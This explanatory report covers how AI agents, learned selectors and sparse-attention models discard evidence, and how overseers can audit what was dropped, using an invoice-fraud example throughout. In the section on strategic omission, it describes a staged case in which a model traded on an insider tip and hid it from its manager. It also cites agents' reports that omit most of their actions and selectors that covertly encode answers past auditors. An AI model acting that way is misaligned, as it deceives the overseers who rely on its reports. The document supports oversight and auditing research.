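# When AI systems choose which evidence to ignore, and whether overseers can check the choice

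## What it means for an AI system to select its evidence

An AI system usually has access to far more material than it uses to answer a question or carry out a task. It may search thousands of pages and read a handful. Software may shorten a long working session to a summary, and the final report will mention only some of what happened. Each of these steps determines what counts as evidence. The people responsible for the system can usually inspect what was selected, but the rest is harder to retrieve and often nobody has kept it.

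A *selector* is any component, learned from data or written as a rule, that decides which items of evidence go forward at a given step. The *candidate pool* is the set of items it chooses from. The selector splits the pool into a *kept set*, which it passes on, and a *discarded set*, which is everything else. A *selection log* records the pool, both sets and, where the software exposes them, the scores or probabilities behind the choice. The *overseer* is the person or institution responsible for checking the system's conduct. A *monitor* is a person or program that reads some record of the system's behavior and looks for problems. A company's audit department is an overseer, and it might run a monitor that scans records for suspicious payments.

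### How text reaches a language model

Language models process text as *tokens*, chunks about the size of a short word or a piece of a longer one. The *context window* is all the text a model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares it to working memory. Instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool results all count toward its limit. Within the window, a mechanism called *attention* computes how much each token should draw on the others. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* says that n tokens have n² pairwise relationships, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs. Some models use *sparse attention*, which saves work by computing only some of these pairs, so attention itself also selects what the model uses.

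In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a document store for passages related to the question and pastes them into the prompt. An *agent* is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model requests a search or a calculation, ordinary code runs it, the result goes into the context, and the model produces its next request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) uses the word *harness* for all the code that executes between model calls. The harness runs the tools, assembles each prompt, and replaces old history with something shorter when the context window fills up (*compaction*). It also writes whatever logs exist. The harness therefore has a large effect on the outcome, because the contents of the window are the main thing that determines the quality of a response, according to *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*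 (2026).

### A supplier check, from search to payment advice

Suppose a company's accounts department asks an agent whether a supplier is safe to pay. The supplier's latest invoice is for $48,000 and lists new bank details. The company's files hold 200 documents that mention the supplier. The agent searches them and opens 12. Partway through, the harness compacts the agent's history. The agent then calls two services that check bank accounts, and they disagree. In a five-line report, the agent states that the supplier's registration is valid, the contract is in force, the amount matches the order, and the account check found no problem, and it recommends paying the invoice.

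| Step | What dropped out | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 188 documents, among them an email warning that fraudsters are posing as the supplier | Whoever runs the search tool, if the tool logs its full ranking. The agent's own record shows the 12 documents it opened. |
| Compaction | A contract clause that requires a phone call before any change of bank details | Anyone with a saved copy of the full history. The model itself now has only the summary. |
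| Conflicting tool results | One service's finding that the account is in another name | Anyone who reads the full record, since both results are in it. The reason for preferring one may appear nowhere. |
| Report | The disagreement, the compaction and the 188 unread documents | Anyone who compares the report with the full record. The clerk who receives five lines cannot. |

Losses early in the chain are the hardest to detect later. A monitor that compares the report with the agent's record would find the mismatched account name but miss the fraud warning, because the warning never entered the record.

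Visibility is just as uneven in commercial tools. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes a session of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and labels each item by what the user's terminal shows. When the agent reads a 2,400-token file, the user sees only one line with the file's name. A helper agent reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns 420 to the main agent. When the session is compacted into a summary, the user is told that this happened but does not see the summarizing, and the full tool outputs leave the context. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents' final reports referred to only 9.4% of the actions the agents had executed, on average, across 5,115 sessions.

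### Why not keep everything

The supplier agent could, in principle, have read all 200 documents. At 3,000 tokens each, they total 600,000 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for one of the strongest current models, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, so they would all fit. It lists a price of $10 per million input tokens, which doubles for prompts above 272,000 tokens. Reading the whole file once would cost $12, compared with 36 cents for the 12 documents. The agent also sends its context back to the model at every step, which would add about $1.20 per further step even at the discounted rate for repeated text. That is a lot for one invoice among thousands. If there were 400 documents of the same length, they would exceed the window, and the agent would have to leave some out of its context.

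Besides taking up money and space, irrelevant text makes models worse at answering. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put "Computers are useful", a sentence that offers no rival answer, in front of "The capital of Germany is" and measured the score the model gave to "Berlin" as the next word. The score fell by 1.1 on a logarithmic scale, which cuts Berlin's weight to about a third before the model compares it with other candidates. These were small open models, much less capable than the ones in commercial agents, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

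Researchers disagree about whether longer inputs alone worsen model performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) replaced irrelevant text with blank space and still found that performance fell as inputs grew, though it rose in a few cases. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many small items to process in one prompt, then more than doubled the input's length by adding filler to each item. Success rates hardly changed when the number of items stayed the same. If the second result holds more widely, dropping whole documents would help more than trimming each one.

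A small language model can select evidence fairly accurately. *FocusAgent* (Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues, 2025) uses one to read each web page before the main agent does, pick out the lines that seem relevant to the task, and delete the rest. On a set of routine office tasks, this cut about 61% of the text. An agent that received full pages solved 53.6% of the tasks, while agents that received trimmed pages solved between 43.9% and 53.2%, depending on which small model did the trimming.

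A selector that can keep only a limited amount of evidence also has to guess what will matter later. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes compaction as a game in which the selector first picks a limited subset of items, and an opponent then asks a question that must be answered from that subset alone. Similarly, the supplier agent's harness compacted the history before anyone had run the account checks that would make the phone-call clause important.

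### Three audit questions

Suppose the company pays the invoice and the money goes to a fraudster. An overseer will want to know what the selector discarded, whether that material was relevant, and whether discarding it changed the outcome. Each question needs different data, though people often treat them as one.

A selection log records what the selector discarded. Shah and Kathrotia argue that harness code should write these logs and store them where the agent cannot modify them, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. Logs vary in how much detail they keep. When FocusAgent deletes lines from a page, for example, it leaves a placeholder with only the number of lines removed, so a reader cannot tell from that record what the lines contained.

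To check whether the discarded items were relevant, the overseer needs a person or another model to read them against a stated standard. A list of file names is not enough for this, so someone must have kept the text. The result also depends on the standard. The fraud warning might not count as relevant if the standard is "mentions this supplier's bank details", but it would if the standard is "bears on whether this invoice is genuine". The share of discarded items that were relevant is called *elusion*, a term from the review of documents for lawsuits.

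To find out whether discarding an item changed the outcome, overseers need a *counterfactual replay*, which means running the same step again with the discarded item restored, or a kept item removed, and seeing whether the result differs. They can't determine this from a log or a relevance judgment, because the agent might have recommended payment even if it had read the fraud warning.

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) measured how closely a document's relevance matches its effect on an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. They deleted each document the agent read, one at a time, reran the search from that point, and compared the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns with the original run. They also scored each document's relevance the conventional way, by giving it to a model with no history and checking whether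 the model's answer improved. Across 23,322 observations, the effect and relevance scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.026).

In one of their cases, an agent had to find the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early passage gave the governor's name, Linda Lingle, but not her party, so it could not answer the question on its own. But the agent used the name in its next query, which found the party. In the supplier's file, an old staff directory could be useful in the same way if it named a finance officer whose name led to the fraud warning.

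About 36% of the documents in the study looked useless when the model had no history, yet removing them made the run worse. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out that only 3.3% of documents improved the standalone answer at all, so almost any document that mattered to the run would look useless by that measure. When they measured relevance with search-engine scores instead, the 36% share fell to 27%. Final answers also got very slightly better on average after a deletion, which suggests that some of the individual differences arose because any disturbance can change the course of the run. The study removed documents the agent had read, but an overseer worried about omissions needs to add back documents it left unread.

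A placebo helps with the stray differences. *ReplayRCA* (2026) restores the agent's environment to the moment before a chosen action, checks that every recorded observation comes back byte for byte, substitutes a different action and lets the agent continue. It then does the same with the original action, so that both arms go through the restart and both have fresh randomness. Applied to a discarded item *d*, the comparison would be:

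effect of *d* = average outcome with *d* restored − average outcome of the placebo replay

In the supplier case, the outcome could be scored 1 if the agent refuses the payment and 0 if it approves, then averaged over many replays. Restoring is the hard part. *ReplayRCA* works in a deterministic environment, but a live bank-checking service is not deterministic. With the fraud warning back in its context, the agent might also make a call it never made before, and no log would contain the response.

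*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) compares only the model's decision at a single point, because rerunning a whole task is costly and later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons. This comparison would show whether the fraud warning changed the agent's next step, but not whether the warning would have stopped the payment. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) requires an actual rerun before anyone attributes a failure to the agent's history. Its survey of earlier replay methods also identifies weaknesses, including that REFLECT reports no measurement of how faithfully its replays reproduce the original run.

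An audit method that answers one question well can hide the answer to another. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a case of this for agents that research a disputed claim. Suppose two agents search the same fixed pool of candidate documents, one with supporting documents ranked first and the other with opposing documents first. A statistical correction can use the documents each agent opened to estimate which way the whole pool leans. If the correction works, both searches yield the same estimate on average, so the estimates can't be used to tell how differently the two agents' reading was slanted. Measuring that difference requires intervening on the search itself.

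### Accidental loss, learned bias and strategic omission

A log entry for a discarded item looks the same whatever caused the loss. *Accidental loss* happens when a length limit or a careless rewrite removes something that no part of the system was disposed to remove. The missing phone-call clause may be an example. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which compaction methods kept, on average, only 17% of the constraints users had set.

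*Learned bias* is a selector's consistent tendency to favor some kinds of evidence because of its training or the way it scores items. Kerboua and colleagues note that search by similarity of meaning tends to find the parts of a web page that match the task's wording and miss the parts that record the effects of earlier actions. A similar search for "supplier invoice payment" would rank a hundred old invoices above one fraud warning. The bias can also reinforce itself. Xiao and colleagues describe how an early supporting document can lead an agent to issue similar queries, open more supporting results and stop before finding any counterevidence.

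*Strategic omission* means leaving something out because its absence serves an objective. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets a demanding test for strategic deception in general, requiring evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects its output on that basis. *When Agents Collude* (2026) contains an example that comes close to meeting this test. In a simulated trading firm, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, traded on an insider tip. Its private reasoning proposed "tactfully omitting any reference to insider information", and its report to the manager cited only public market data. The example shows that the behavior can occur in a staged setting with readable reasoning, but not how often it occurs elsewhere.

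Without such reasoning to read, the causes are hard to tell apart. Any of the three could explain why the supplier agent's report left out the mismatched account name. Shi and colleagues describe varying the incentive as one approach. An overseer could run the case with and without a reward for clearing invoices quickly, and check whether the agent omits the name only when the reward is offered. *MCAIR* (2026) counts a report as unfaithful when it claims a completed task that the execution record does not support. It treats this as a mismatch between two records and makes no claim about deception.

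Most measurements so far concern accidental loss and learned bias. Shi and colleagues surveyed 50 benchmarks for misleading output by language models and classed 58% as testing side effects of training. They describe tests of strategic deception as being at an early stage. All 50 benchmarks test whether models make things up, but only 18% also test whether they leave things out. Omission is awkward to test because someone must first specify what the system should have said.

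## Learned gates, and why checking only the kept evidence is not enough

Some selectors are neural networks that learn from data which evidence to pass on. Researchers developed many of them to make predictions explainable. If a model classifies an image from five pixels, or a review from ten words, a person can look at those pixels or words to see what the decision was based on. An overseer who checks a system by reading its kept set relies on the same reasoning, which can fail completely even when every prediction is correct.

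### Two networks trained together

The selector reads the whole input, which has D features (the pixels of an image, say, or the words of a text), and outputs a probability of keeping each one. The software draws a *mask* of ones and zeros from these probabilities and blanks out every feature with a zero. A second network, the *predictor*, receives only the masked input and outputs a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts both networks at once to maximize the average of

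log(probability the predictor gives the correct label) − λ × (number of features kept)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second penalizes each kept feature, with λ setting the size of the penalty. Unlike attention weights, which people also read as explanations, a zero in the mask removes the feature's value altogether.

In 2016 Lei and colleagues trained such a pair to extract *rationales*, short passages that are enough to classify a text, and added a penalty that favors consecutive words. L2X, from 2018, keeps a fixed number of features, while INVASE, from about the same time, lets the number vary and penalizes each one it keeps. *Explainability as statistical inference* (Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues, 2023) showed that all of these methods fit one statistical model. They differ mainly in how they draw the mask, how they limit its size and what they put in place of the missing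 features. Researchers still use this design for text. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025), one network decides whether to keep each token and another predicts from the tokens that remain.

### One blank pixel can carry the answer

Suppose a selector and a predictor learn to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs, and the top corners of every photo are blank. The selector receives the whole photo and keeps only the top-left pixel if it shows a cat, or the top-right pixel if it shows a dog. The predictor has learned that left means cat and right means dog, so accuracy is perfect even though the predictor receives only one blank pixel per photo.

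An auditor who reads the kept pixel finds it blank. Comparing many photos might show that a kept pixel in the top-left always goes with "cat", but that only repeats the verdict. The selector may have relied on the animal's ears, or on the sofas that cats happened to sit on in its training photos. The evidence for either is in the discarded pixels.

Training favors this arrangement. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved that, for problems with K possible labels and D features, the best-scoring selector and predictor keep at most one feature per input if K is at most D, the input fully determines the label, and the penalty rises with every feature kept.

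The proof depends on the number of distinct masks. With D features, there are D masks that keep exactly one. If the number of labels, K, is no larger than D, each label can have its own mask, so the selector can classify the input itself and signal the label by which feature it keeps. The predictor then gets every label right. A larger selection could not be more accurate and would incur a larger penalty.

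Masks that keep a few features can carry much more. The number of different masks with at most j features is

C(D,0) + C(D,1) + … + C(D,j)

where C(D,i) is the number of ways to choose i features out of D. For a 28-by-28 image, D is 784, and masks with at most two pixels come in 307,721 forms. Jethani and colleagues use this count to extend the result to uncertain labels, where each form of the mask stands for a set of probabilities ("80% cat, 20% dog") instead of a single answer.

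The lemma describes the best possible score, which real training may not reach. But L2X came close on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It classified 96.0% of them correctly using one pixel from each image, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw every pixel. INVASE seemed to train poorly on these images and kept much the same pixels for every digit.

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which photos of boats and photos of islands contain sea and sky equally often. The selector sends a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Neither patch distinguishes the classes in the original photos. A blank pixel would at least look suspicious, but an auditor might well accept a patch of sea as a reason for "boat".

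The cat-and-dog code works only if the predictor has learned it, so it is less of a worry with two models that never trained together. Another kind of encoding does not require the predictor to learn a code. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes movie reviews such as "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." A selector can read the whole sentence, classify the review as negative, and keep only "terrible", because that word signals a bad review more reliably than "not great" does. The word describes the reviewer's day, but any reader would take it as negative. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations that a large language model generated for the sentiment of movie reviews. In the supplier check, a selector that had already decided on payment could forward the words "approved, no concerns" from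 an unrelated invoice.

### Features that steer the decision and never appear

Joint training also hides features that determine which other evidence matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether patients with chest pain will die. Troponin is a blood marker of heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the most informative next evidence, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be. A selector can use the troponin value to choose which image to pass on, but leave out the value itself. The predictor can then infer from the type of image whether troponin was abnormal.

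Jethani and colleagues prove that omitting the branching feature scores better on the training objective whenever the data has such a branching structure and each branch uses a different set of features. A selector that keeps only the features a branch needs allows predictions as good as one that also keeps the branching feature, and it incurs a smaller penalty because it keeps fewer features. In three artificial datasets with one branching feature, which mattered for every input, INVASE kept that feature for between 38% and 47% of inputs and L2X for between 24% and 62%. The theory predicts 0%, and Jethani and colleagues attribute the difference to incomplete training and, for L2X, to a feature allowance large enough to include the branching feature.

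The supplier's file also has a branching feature, the change of bank details, which determines whether the account check or the purchase order matters more. A selector trained this way could forward the right one each time while always omitting the change.

Puli and colleagues' definition of encoding covers the blank pixel, the misplaced "terrible" and the missing troponin value. A selection encodes if, for some selections that really occur,

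P(label | kept values, and the fact that the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | kept values)

Without encoding, the two sides are equal, and someone who reads the kept values has all the information that the selection carries about the label.

### Scoring with an independent predictor

Jethani and colleagues' remedy is to keep the predictor from learning the code. They train a separate one, EVAL-X, on masks that keep each feature with probability one half regardless of the input. The position of a kept feature then has no connection with the label, so EVAL-X can learn only from the values. Given one blank corner of a cat or dog photo, it would have to guess. They also built REAL-X, a selector trained against a predictor of this kind from the start. On the handwritten digits, the two scores came apart sharply for the older methods:

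| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With ten digits, 11.4% is close to guessing. REAL-X also kept the branching feature every time in the three artificial datasets. Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether each selection contained enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. They gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of 4.

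However, a good EVAL-X score does not rule out encoding. Puli and colleagues show this with three fair coins, *a*, *b* and *c*. If *c* is 1, the label matches *a* 90% of the time, and otherwise it matches *b* 90% of the time. A selector that may keep only one coin uses *c* to choose, keeping *a* if *c* is 1 and *b* otherwise. As in the troponin example, *c* determines the choice but stays hidden. Given only *a*, an ideal EVAL-X assigns a 70% chance that the label matches it, so it predicts *a*. That prediction is right 90% of the time, because the selector keeps *a* only when *a* is relevant. Comparing accuracies would therefore show no drop. Always keeping *c* would encode nothing but score worse, because *c* alone does not help predict the label.

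They prove that the selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score is always non-encoding, but a selector that can keep only a few features may be unable to reach it. Their score, STRIPE-X, measures how much information the fact of selection adds to the kept values. They prove that it ranks every non-encoding selection above every encoding one.

EVAL-X can also miss encoding in text. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) selected words from movie reviews by how strongly they were associated with each label. It used nothing from the model except its predicted labels. With ten tokens per review, EVAL-X accuracy reached 83.7%, which was above the detection cutoff, so the encoding was not detected.

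Senetaire and colleagues fill in the features missing from the predictor's input with several sets of plausible values and average the predictions. The predictor in the cat-and-dog example would then get complete-looking photos and have trouble telling which corner was original. They found that this led to more reasonable selections, but the method requires a good model of what the missing values could have been, and a predictor might learn to recognize crude substitutes.

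### Selecting without seeing the rest

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) show in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* that a selection reveals nothing extra about the label or the discarded features exactly when the probability of making it depends only on the values of the selected features. If changing a discarded feature would change that probability, the selection reveals something about that feature.

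Their smallest example has two features, each 0 or 1, and the label is their sum. The selector keeps the first feature when both are 1, keeps nothing when both are 0, and otherwise keeps the second. The selector discards 62.5% of the features on average, but a predictor can still recover the label and both original values every time from what is left, since an empty set, for example, means that both are 0.

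Auditors can test this condition by looking for two inputs that agree on every kept feature but differ elsewhere, and checking whether the selector gives that selection the same probability for both. A cat photo and a dog photo with identical blank corners would expose the pixel code. One pair with different probabilities proves leakage, but proving there is none means ruling out every such pair. Auditors also need the discarded features and the ability to rerun the selector, so they cannot do this test with the kept set alone.

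Oosterhuis and colleagues ran a related check on REAL-X. They made a problem small enough that they could calculate, for each number of selected features, the best accuracy any selector could achieve without leakage. L2X, INVASE and REAL-X all exceeded that limit, as did TabNet, another popular method. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, although the label depended on ten.

The paper's own method, SUWR, starts with every feature hidden. At each step it uses only the features it has already revealed to decide whether to stop or reveal more, and it cannot undo a choice. Its decisions never use hidden values, so they cannot leak them. The drawback is that the first choice is blind, so its probabilities must be the same for every input. If all combinations of feature values can occur and the selector may keep only one feature, the whole selection is blind. SUWR also runs the selector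 again at every step, which is slow for large inputs. But on small pictures of clothing, six patches chosen by SUWR gave better accuracy than ten patches from a method that always looks at the same positions.

An agent that opens files one by one, choosing the next based on what it has read so far, works in a similar order. A search engine usually doesn't, because it scores the contents of every document before the agent sees any of them.

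### Adding a hostile selector

Wäldchen and colleagues let the selector see everything and add an opponent. Their setup borrows its names from *interactive proofs*, a branch of complexity theory in which a verifier with limited powers checks claims from an untrusted prover. Arthur, the verifier, is a classifier that sees only the features it receives and may answer "don't know". Merlin, the selector, picks features that lead Arthur to the right label, while Morgana, the opponent, picks features from the same input that lead Arthur to the wrong one. Arthur cannot tell which of them sent the features.

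Morgana makes the sea-and-sky code fail. If Arthur takes sky to mean "island", Morgana can send the sky from a boat photo, and Arthur will misclassify it. Training then pushes Arthur to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky, so Merlin has to send something that appears only in boat photos or only in island photos.

The guarantee uses two error rates that anyone can measure on test data. The *completeness error* is how often Arthur fails to give the right label on Merlin's features, and the *soundness error* is how often Morgana gets Arthur to give the wrong label. Let ε be the share of inputs on which either error occurs when Morgana plays perfectly and Arthur is the best verifier for Merlin's strategy. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that Merlin's features completely determine the label on some set of inputs covering at least 1 − ε of the data.

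The argument covers only the set of inputs on which Arthur makes neither mistake. If a feature that Merlin sends from a boat photo in this set also appeared in an island photo, Morgana could send it from there, and Arthur would say "boat". Arthur would then have failed on the island photo, so that photo isn't in the set.

Wäldchen and colleagues use 14 pictures in two classes to illustrate how much the restriction to this set matters. In the first class, "one fish or many fruit", six pictures show a single fish each and one shows six pieces of fruit. In the second, "one fruit or many fish", six pictures each show one of those pieces of fruit and one shows all six fish. Merlin sends a fish to indicate the first class and a fruit to indicate the second. This fails only for the two crowded pictures, so ε is 1/7. But each fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish gives no information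 about the class. It becomes perfect evidence only after someone removes the two crowded pictures, and an auditor who sees just the fish can't know whether its picture was one of them.

A second theorem covers the whole dataset. It concerns *precision*, the chance that a random input containing Merlin's feature has the same label as the input Merlin took it from. For two equally common classes,

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − rε_s / (1 − ε_c + rε_s), where r = κ/α

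Here ε_c is the completeness error and ε_s is the soundness error. κ measures how unevenly a group of features can cluster in the two classes, and is 6 in the fish and fruit example. α compares Morgana's success at exploiting Merlin's features with Merlin's own success. If both errors are 10%, the guaranteed precision is 80% when r is 1, but only 50%, no better than chance, when r is 6.

Nobody can yet confirm that κ is small for a real dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues suspect that Merlin would struggle to find the features that exploit κ even where it is large. In their tests on pairs of handwritten digits, the bound with r set to a constant always stayed below the precision they estimated directly, which supports the assumption for small images. The theorems also assume two classes and one correct label per input.

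Another test of the scheme used a hiring problem, with US census records and a classifier trained to accept only men. Merlin could send one feature and was penalized for sending "sex". Without Morgana, Merlin maintained the discrimination by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When training also required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, Merlin went back to sending "sex" despite the penalty. A heavier penalty stopped Merlin from sending "sex" and ended the discrimination, but accuracy fell to 45%.

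Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could test a company's hiring system with its own Morgana, which would have to be at least as capable as the company's Merlin. For records with 14 features, a perfect Morgana is feasible because it only has to try 3,432 sets of seven. Large images and long documents have too many combinations for this. The researchers had removed "marital status" and "relationship" from the records because both correlate strongly with sex. If those features were left in, Merlin could use them to communicate a person's sex, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as discrimination.

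### The same game with language models

In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) adapted the scheme to retrieval-augmented generation. Arthur is a language model that answers a question from a document. To see which sentences matter, the software blocks them one at a time and records how the model's probability of the correct answer changes. Merlin then hides the sentences whose loss lowers that probability least, and Morgana hides those whose loss is most likely to produce a wrong answer. In training, each hides about 60% of the document, and Arthur learns from both versions as well as the original. To fit the two-class theory, the paper counts every answer as correct or incorrect.

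This made models much less willing to answer without evidence. After ordinary fine-tuning on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, a model with about one billion parameters avoided a wrong answer on only 26% of Morgana's documents. With Merlin and Morgana in the training, the rate was 90%, and accuracy on unaltered documents was 83% instead of 80%. But on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, a four-billion-parameter model's rate of avoiding wrong answers on Morgana's documents fell from 92% to 85%. The rates for Morgana's documents count only questions that the model answers correctly from the full document.

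Deiseroth and colleagues convert the error rates into the minimum information that must have passed from document to answer. With both errors at 10%, that minimum is 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. Their formula contains neither κ nor α, which amounts to setting both to 1. Wäldchen and colleagues' theorem implies that a weak Morgana can then make the score too high, because failing to find tricks makes the soundness error look small and there is no α to correct for this. Parcalabescu, in a 2026 article also called *Bounding Hallucinations*, writes instead that a weak Morgana can only make the score too pessimistic. Merlin and Morgana use the same method to rank sentences, and Parcalabescu reports that the method's choices agree closely with an exhaustive search, which partly addresses the problem.

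Parcalabescu also tested the training on the public case file of a German hydrogen pipeline. Each of 100 questions asked whether the project met a legal condition, and for 22 of them the file did not contain the answer. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with Merlin and Morgana identified 20 of the 22 as unanswerable from the file. The same model with standard training identified 11. Of two commercial models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 identified 16 and Claude Opus 5 identified 6. Each system answered each question once, so the smaller differences may be chance.

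These questions were unanswerable because necessary information was missing, which a careful reader can notice. Missing counterevidence is harder to notice. The 12 documents that the supplier agent opened seem to support paying the invoice, and they don't look incomplete without the fraud warning. A model could base its answer entirely on those documents, earn a high score for doing so, and still recommend the payment.

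## Token selection inside the model: sparse attention and cache eviction

A document in the prompt can become partly or wholly unavailable to the model before it answers. Some models select which earlier tokens to use for each token they process. Some software that runs models also deletes stored data for tokens it scores as unimportant. Neither process changes the prompt's text, so an overseer could have a complete copy of a prompt containing a fraud warning and not know that most of the warning was unavailable to the model when it wrote its answer.

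A language model passes text through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, every token gets a *query*, a *key* and a *value*, which are lists of numbers. Attention compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, converts the results into weights that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so software stores them in the *KV cache* and reads them again for each new token. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (Ho, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) calculates that Qwen-3.5-397B, a large open model, reads 15 GB of cache for each token it generates when the context is a million tokens long.

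### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention chooses tokens

*DeepSeek Sparse Attention* (DSA), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reduces this cost by adding a small selector, the *lightning indexer*, ahead of the main attention step. The company's technical report *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the score that the indexer computes for each earlier token:

I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s))

Here t is the current token and s is an earlier one. The indexer has several *heads*, numbered j, each with its own query for the current token. The product q(t,j) · k(s) is large when that query aligns with the earlier token's key. ReLU turns negative products into zero, and w(t,j) sets how much each head counts. If two heads have products of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5.

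The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and computes attention over those alone. It ignores the token ranked 2,049th, however close its score was to the cutoff. The limit is the same whether a question depends on five tokens or 5,000.

DeepSeek trained the indexer in two stages, starting from a finished model with full attention. In the first, the model kept using full attention and only the indexer learned. Its target was the model's own attention, added up across heads and rescaled to sum to 1, and the training loss was

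L = Σ_t KL( p(t) ‖ softmax(I(t)) )

where p(t) is that target, softmax turns the indexer's scores into proportions, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. This took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens. In the second stage, the model used only the selected tokens, and both parts trained together for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens. The main model learned from predicting the next token, while the indexer still learned only from imitating attention.

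The indexer therefore isn't trained directly on prediction accuracy, unlike the learned gates that encode an answer in their choice of a pixel. But in the second stage, the loss compares the indexer with attention over only the tokens the indexer kept. If the indexer drops a token that full attention would have used, that token is also missing from the target, so the loss doesn't penalize the mistake.

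DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality in the sparse model compared with V3.1-Terminus, the full-attention model it started from. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. These scores are averages over many questions, so some kinds of content could have lost influence while others gained it.

By late 2026, several production models used the method. *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) adds GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and GLM-5.2. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the modified version on which the delivery company Meituan built LongCat-2.0. Ho and colleagues also list MiniMax-M3 as having an indexer, whereas Kimi-K3 keeps ordinary full attention.

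According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), some of the model's layers combine each short run of tokens into a single cache entry, then use the indexer to select among these entries. *StreamIndex* (2026) reports that each entry covers four tokens and that the indexer keeps 512 or 1,024 entries. Other layers compress the text much more heavily but keep every entry. A sentence that one layer leaves out can therefore still reach the output through another, in less detail.

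In all of these models, a token that isn't selected stays in the cache. The indexer scores it again when the model generates the next token, and at other layers, so the model could skip a fraud warning while writing the first line of a report and select it while writing the second.

### Eviction removes tokens for good

*KV-cache eviction* saves memory by deleting the keys and values of some tokens. After that, nothing the model generates can bring them back, even if a later question depends on them. The software has to judge their importance in advance, usually with a simple rule. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five of these rules:

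| Policy | What it keeps |
|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | The first few tokens and the most recent ones |
| H2O | Tokens that have received the most attention so far |
| TOVA | Tokens that receive the most attention from the last token |
| SnapKV | Tokens that receive the most attention from the last few tokens |
| K-Norm | Tokens whose keys are short vectors, because these tend to receive more attention |

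Unlike compaction, eviction does not change the text. The harness may still have the full text of a contract on file after the model has lost its stored data for half the words.

### The size of a full selection log

For DSA, the candidate pool at each step is simply all the earlier tokens, so a list of the kept positions is enough to work out the discarded set. In a context of 128K (131,072) tokens, 2,048 is about 1.6% of the pool. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 61 layers with an indexer in each, according to Dilbaz and colleagues. If each position takes 4 bytes, a common size for a whole number in software, the log needs

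2,048 positions × 61 layers × 4 bytes = 499,712 bytes

or about half a megabyte per generated token. GLM-5 has 78 layers and would need 0.64 MB. A 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3.2 would produce 500 MB of log. The tokens of the prompt make selections too while the model reads them, and logging those for a full 128K prompt would take about 65 GB.

An ideal code could describe any 2,048 positions out of 131,072 in about 1.9 KB per layer, which would reduce the total to 0.12 MB per token. Logging the indexer's scores as well, so that an auditor could see which tokens were narrowly excluded, would add 16 MB per token at 2 bytes per score.

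Neighboring layers also select similar tokens, though the overlap varies by model. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that adjacent layers shared 70–100% of their selected tokens in a 30-billion-parameter test model. Figures from Dilbaz and colleagues work out to less overlap in the full-size models, about 59% in DeepSeek-V3.2 and 41% in GLM-5. GLM-5.2 runs its indexer in only one of every four layers and reuses the result in the other three, so a log of its selections could be a quarter of the size with no loss of detail.

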